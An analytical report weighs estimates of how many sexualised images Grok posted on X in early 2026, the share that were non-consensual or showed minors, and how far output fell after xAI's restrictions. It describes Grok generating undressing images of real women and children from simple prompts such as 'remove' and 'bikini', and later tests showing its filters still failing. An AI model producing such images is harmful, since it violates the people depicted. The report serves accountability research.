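The highest estimate, about 3 million sexualised images, comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted to X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. An AI model classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. The estimate applies that share to all 4.6 million images.

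The Center counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, and of sexual fluids. This includes ordinary bikini pictures, so Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) overstates the Center's finding when it calls the 3 million images "sexually explicit".

According to Red Hot Cyber, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The Center reported that it had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model flags. F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. The true total would be about 2.7 million if nearly all the mistakes were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were mostly missed images. Sampling error is much smaller, about 30,000 images either way, because the sample is so large.

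The figure for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which gives an estimate of 23,338 on X. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Researchers checked these images by hand and kept only those of people who were clearly under 18, so the count probably includes few adults but may have missed older teenagers. Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center separately counted about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

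Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. An image could remain available through a direct link after its post had gone. X's figure of 126 removed posts in Canada may therefore overstate how many images disappeared.

### Why The New York Times counted fewer

A New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41%, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January were sexualised. The newspaper covered nine days and the Center eleven, so comparing their totals overstates the difference between the two estimates. The average rate was about 8,300 sexualised images an hour in the newspaper's estimate and 11,400 in the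 Center's.

Most of the difference between the totals must come from what each group counted. The Center's two extra days account for little of it, because Grok posted only about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December. If 65% of the newspaper's 4.4 million images were sexualised, its total would still be almost 2.9 million.

The newspaper counted only images of women. *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), found that women made up 81% of the people Grok showed in minimal attire. If the same was true of the Center's sample, leaving out men and boys would reduce the 2.9 million to about 2.3 million.

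Differences in definitions and classifiers probably account for the other half a million. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January with two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify whether the picture was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand and described their estimate as conservative. Their article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which may well not flag a picture of an ordinary swimsuit that the Center would have counted.

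Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). This doesn't contradict the other two estimates, because one day can easily differ from a nine-day average.

Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok posted that many sexualised images in about five hours, though most were probably much less explicit than the forum's videos.

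The choice of method matters more for measuring change. If a researcher used the Center's method in January and the newspaper's in June, the sexualised share could appear to fall from 65% to 41% even if Grok had not changed.

### How many of the images were non-consensual?

The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, and it acknowledges that it cannot tell how many people had consented. A picture of a woman in a bikini can look the same whether she requested it, a stranger requested it or Grok invented her. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

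The requests are better evidence on this point. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and almost all of those came from someone who had not written the original post. However, many of these users were only asking Grok a question. Requests for images made up at least a quarter of the posts.

The Guardian reported a smaller but more direct study by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters of the roughly 500 posts in the study were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That share describes only the posts the researcher collected, so multiplying it by 3 million would not give a reliable total. Together with Bouchaud's figures, the study still suggests that non-consensual requests were very common.

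The requests also weaken the companies' claim that "adversarial users" had got round Grok's safeguards. Common words in the image prompts that Bouchaud collected included "her", "remove" and "bikini". AI Forensics concluded in a follow-up policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), that simple, direct prompts had been enough. Some users relied on code words, but many apparently did not need to.

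AI Forensics also points out that an image can be abusive without being sexual. A Muslim woman may feel violated by an edit that removes her hijab. The counts would all exclude such an image unless the edit also sexualised her.

### The fall in mid-January

Bouchaud's study is also the baseline for the only published before-and-after comparison. He collected about 20,000 images that @Grok had made for 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, and had Google's Gemini model describe them. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. He checked 100 images by hand and got similar results. That sample is large enough to reveal a badly faulty classifier, but it leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

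About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of those were not sexualised. Bouchaud looked through them by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his sample. The Center found that sexualised images of children made up 0.5% of its sample, but it used a broader definition and covered a later period, so the two figures may be compatible.

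AI Forensics reported that by 13–14 January, fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire. It gave no sample size for this second figure, but the fall is too large to be due to sampling error unless the sample was tiny.

The number of sexualised images probably fell further than the share, because Grok was also making fewer images overall. If it went from 100,000 images a day to 50,000 while the share in minimal attire dropped from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would fall from 53,000 to 5,000. That is a reduction of more than 90%, much larger than the halving X Corp. reported to the Canadian regulator.

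Part of the fall may reflect a change in who was using Grok. Verified users made 22% of the images before xAI restricted the feature to subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. Subscribers may be more careful about what they request in public. Comparing their images before and after the restriction would help separate this from the effect of the new filters, but AI Forensics did not publish such a comparison.

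The joint statement came too late to explain the fall, but other official action came early enough to do so. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Ofcom, the ICO and the European Commission had all contacted X by 8 January, the day xAI introduced its first restrictions. Social Media Today attributes xAI's changes to the threat of regional bans.

Regulators plausibly prompted xAI's changes, but xAI also faced other pressure. Victims were objecting publicly, newspapers were covering the images every day, and 28 advocacy groups had called on Apple and Google to act. The timing doesn't show whether xAI would have made the same changes without the regulators.

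The fall is also limited to X. In January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who may have been minors. This sample can't be used to estimate how common such images were in Grok's separate app, because much of what people make there stays private. But it shows that the figures for X did not include some of the most explicit material.

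### Tests since the restrictions

Most of the later evidence comes from individual tests and searches. Reuters found in early February that Grok could still make deepfake nudes, according to Social Media Today. In March, Offlimits used Grok to generate a video of a real man undressing.

WIRED searched hundreds of public links in June and found dozens of deepfakes on Grok's website. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that some had appeared on X only days earlier. The website did not show when users had made the images, so others could date from before the January restrictions. The material disappeared after WIRED contacted the companies.

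WIRED also tried some of the problematic prompts on other companies' tools. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Google's Gemini refused one and produced an image for another. The test was too small to measure how often each tool fails, but the refusals suggest that xAI could have blocked more than it did.

Some evidence from June is encouraging. Researchers told WIRED that xAI's filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably less common on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. Their complaints are informative because these users presumably kept trying to make the images and had little reason to exaggerate xAI's success.

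Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's company over the images in November (Huo, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon sue Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over deepfake nonconsensual sexual images*). The company replied that it had tightened Grok's protections, which were "designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of minors or real people (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). That wording describes what the filters are supposed to do, and the parts of the statement that Dupré quotes give no failure rate.

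xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects tips about child sexual abuse material in the United States, could have helped to fill this gap. But Dupré writes that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its tips useless.

### Fifty members of the European Parliament

Between 26 and 30 September 2026, Shultz and colleagues used Google's search tools to look for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

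Far fewer members had a fake image of themselves online:

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images live on a website | 8 |
| A "gateway" page with the member's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| Signs of demand, such as an active page in the member's name or a forum request | 11 |
| A search result whose content was no longer findable and may never have existed | 37 |
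| A search result from a website that authorities had taken down | 26 |

The figures add up to more than 50 because a member can appear in several rows. All eight members with live images were women, or about 3% of the women in the Parliament. Eight is probably an undercount, since Google doesn't index every website and can't search private groups.

A gateway page can do harm even though it is not a deepfake, because it gives visitors the politician's photograph and a tool to digitally undress her in the same place. The search remnants are less serious, but they can keep a woman's name associated with pornography long after the images are gone. Ten members' names still returned results from CFAKE, a deepfake site that authorities had seized almost four months earlier.

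The audit covers only five days, so it can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking. An earlier audit by the same team covered national parliaments and used a smaller set of websites. Shultz and colleagues did not trace which tools made the images, so their results are not evidence about Grok.

### Have users moved to other tools?

A fall in Grok's images would be less of an achievement if the same users had switched to nudification sites. In *Sexualized images on X*, AlgorithmWatch's Marsh writes that the problem on X already went well beyond Grok in January. He quotes a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. He also says X blocked his organisation's research, which would make it harder for outsiders to find out where users have gone.

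The October count of EU visits to the ten largest nudification sites covers a single month, so it can't show whether their traffic rose after xAI restricted Grok. Monthly figures since the autumn of 2025 would be more useful, though a rise in January could still have come from people who first heard of such tools through the Grok scandal.

Researchers also have no comparison group of similar users or countries that regulators left alone, so they can't tell how many people would have lost interest in Grok's bikini pictures anyway. X's plan to geoblock some image generation could have allowed a comparison if researchers had sent the same prompts every week from countries with and without the block, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

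Researchers could also measure the effect of the EU's ban on nudification tools, because it began on 2 December and applies only in the EU. They could compare monthly visits to the same sites from inside and outside the EU before and after that date. They would have to allow for people who hide their location with a VPN, since counting a user in Berlin as a visitor from New York would make the ban look more effective than it was.
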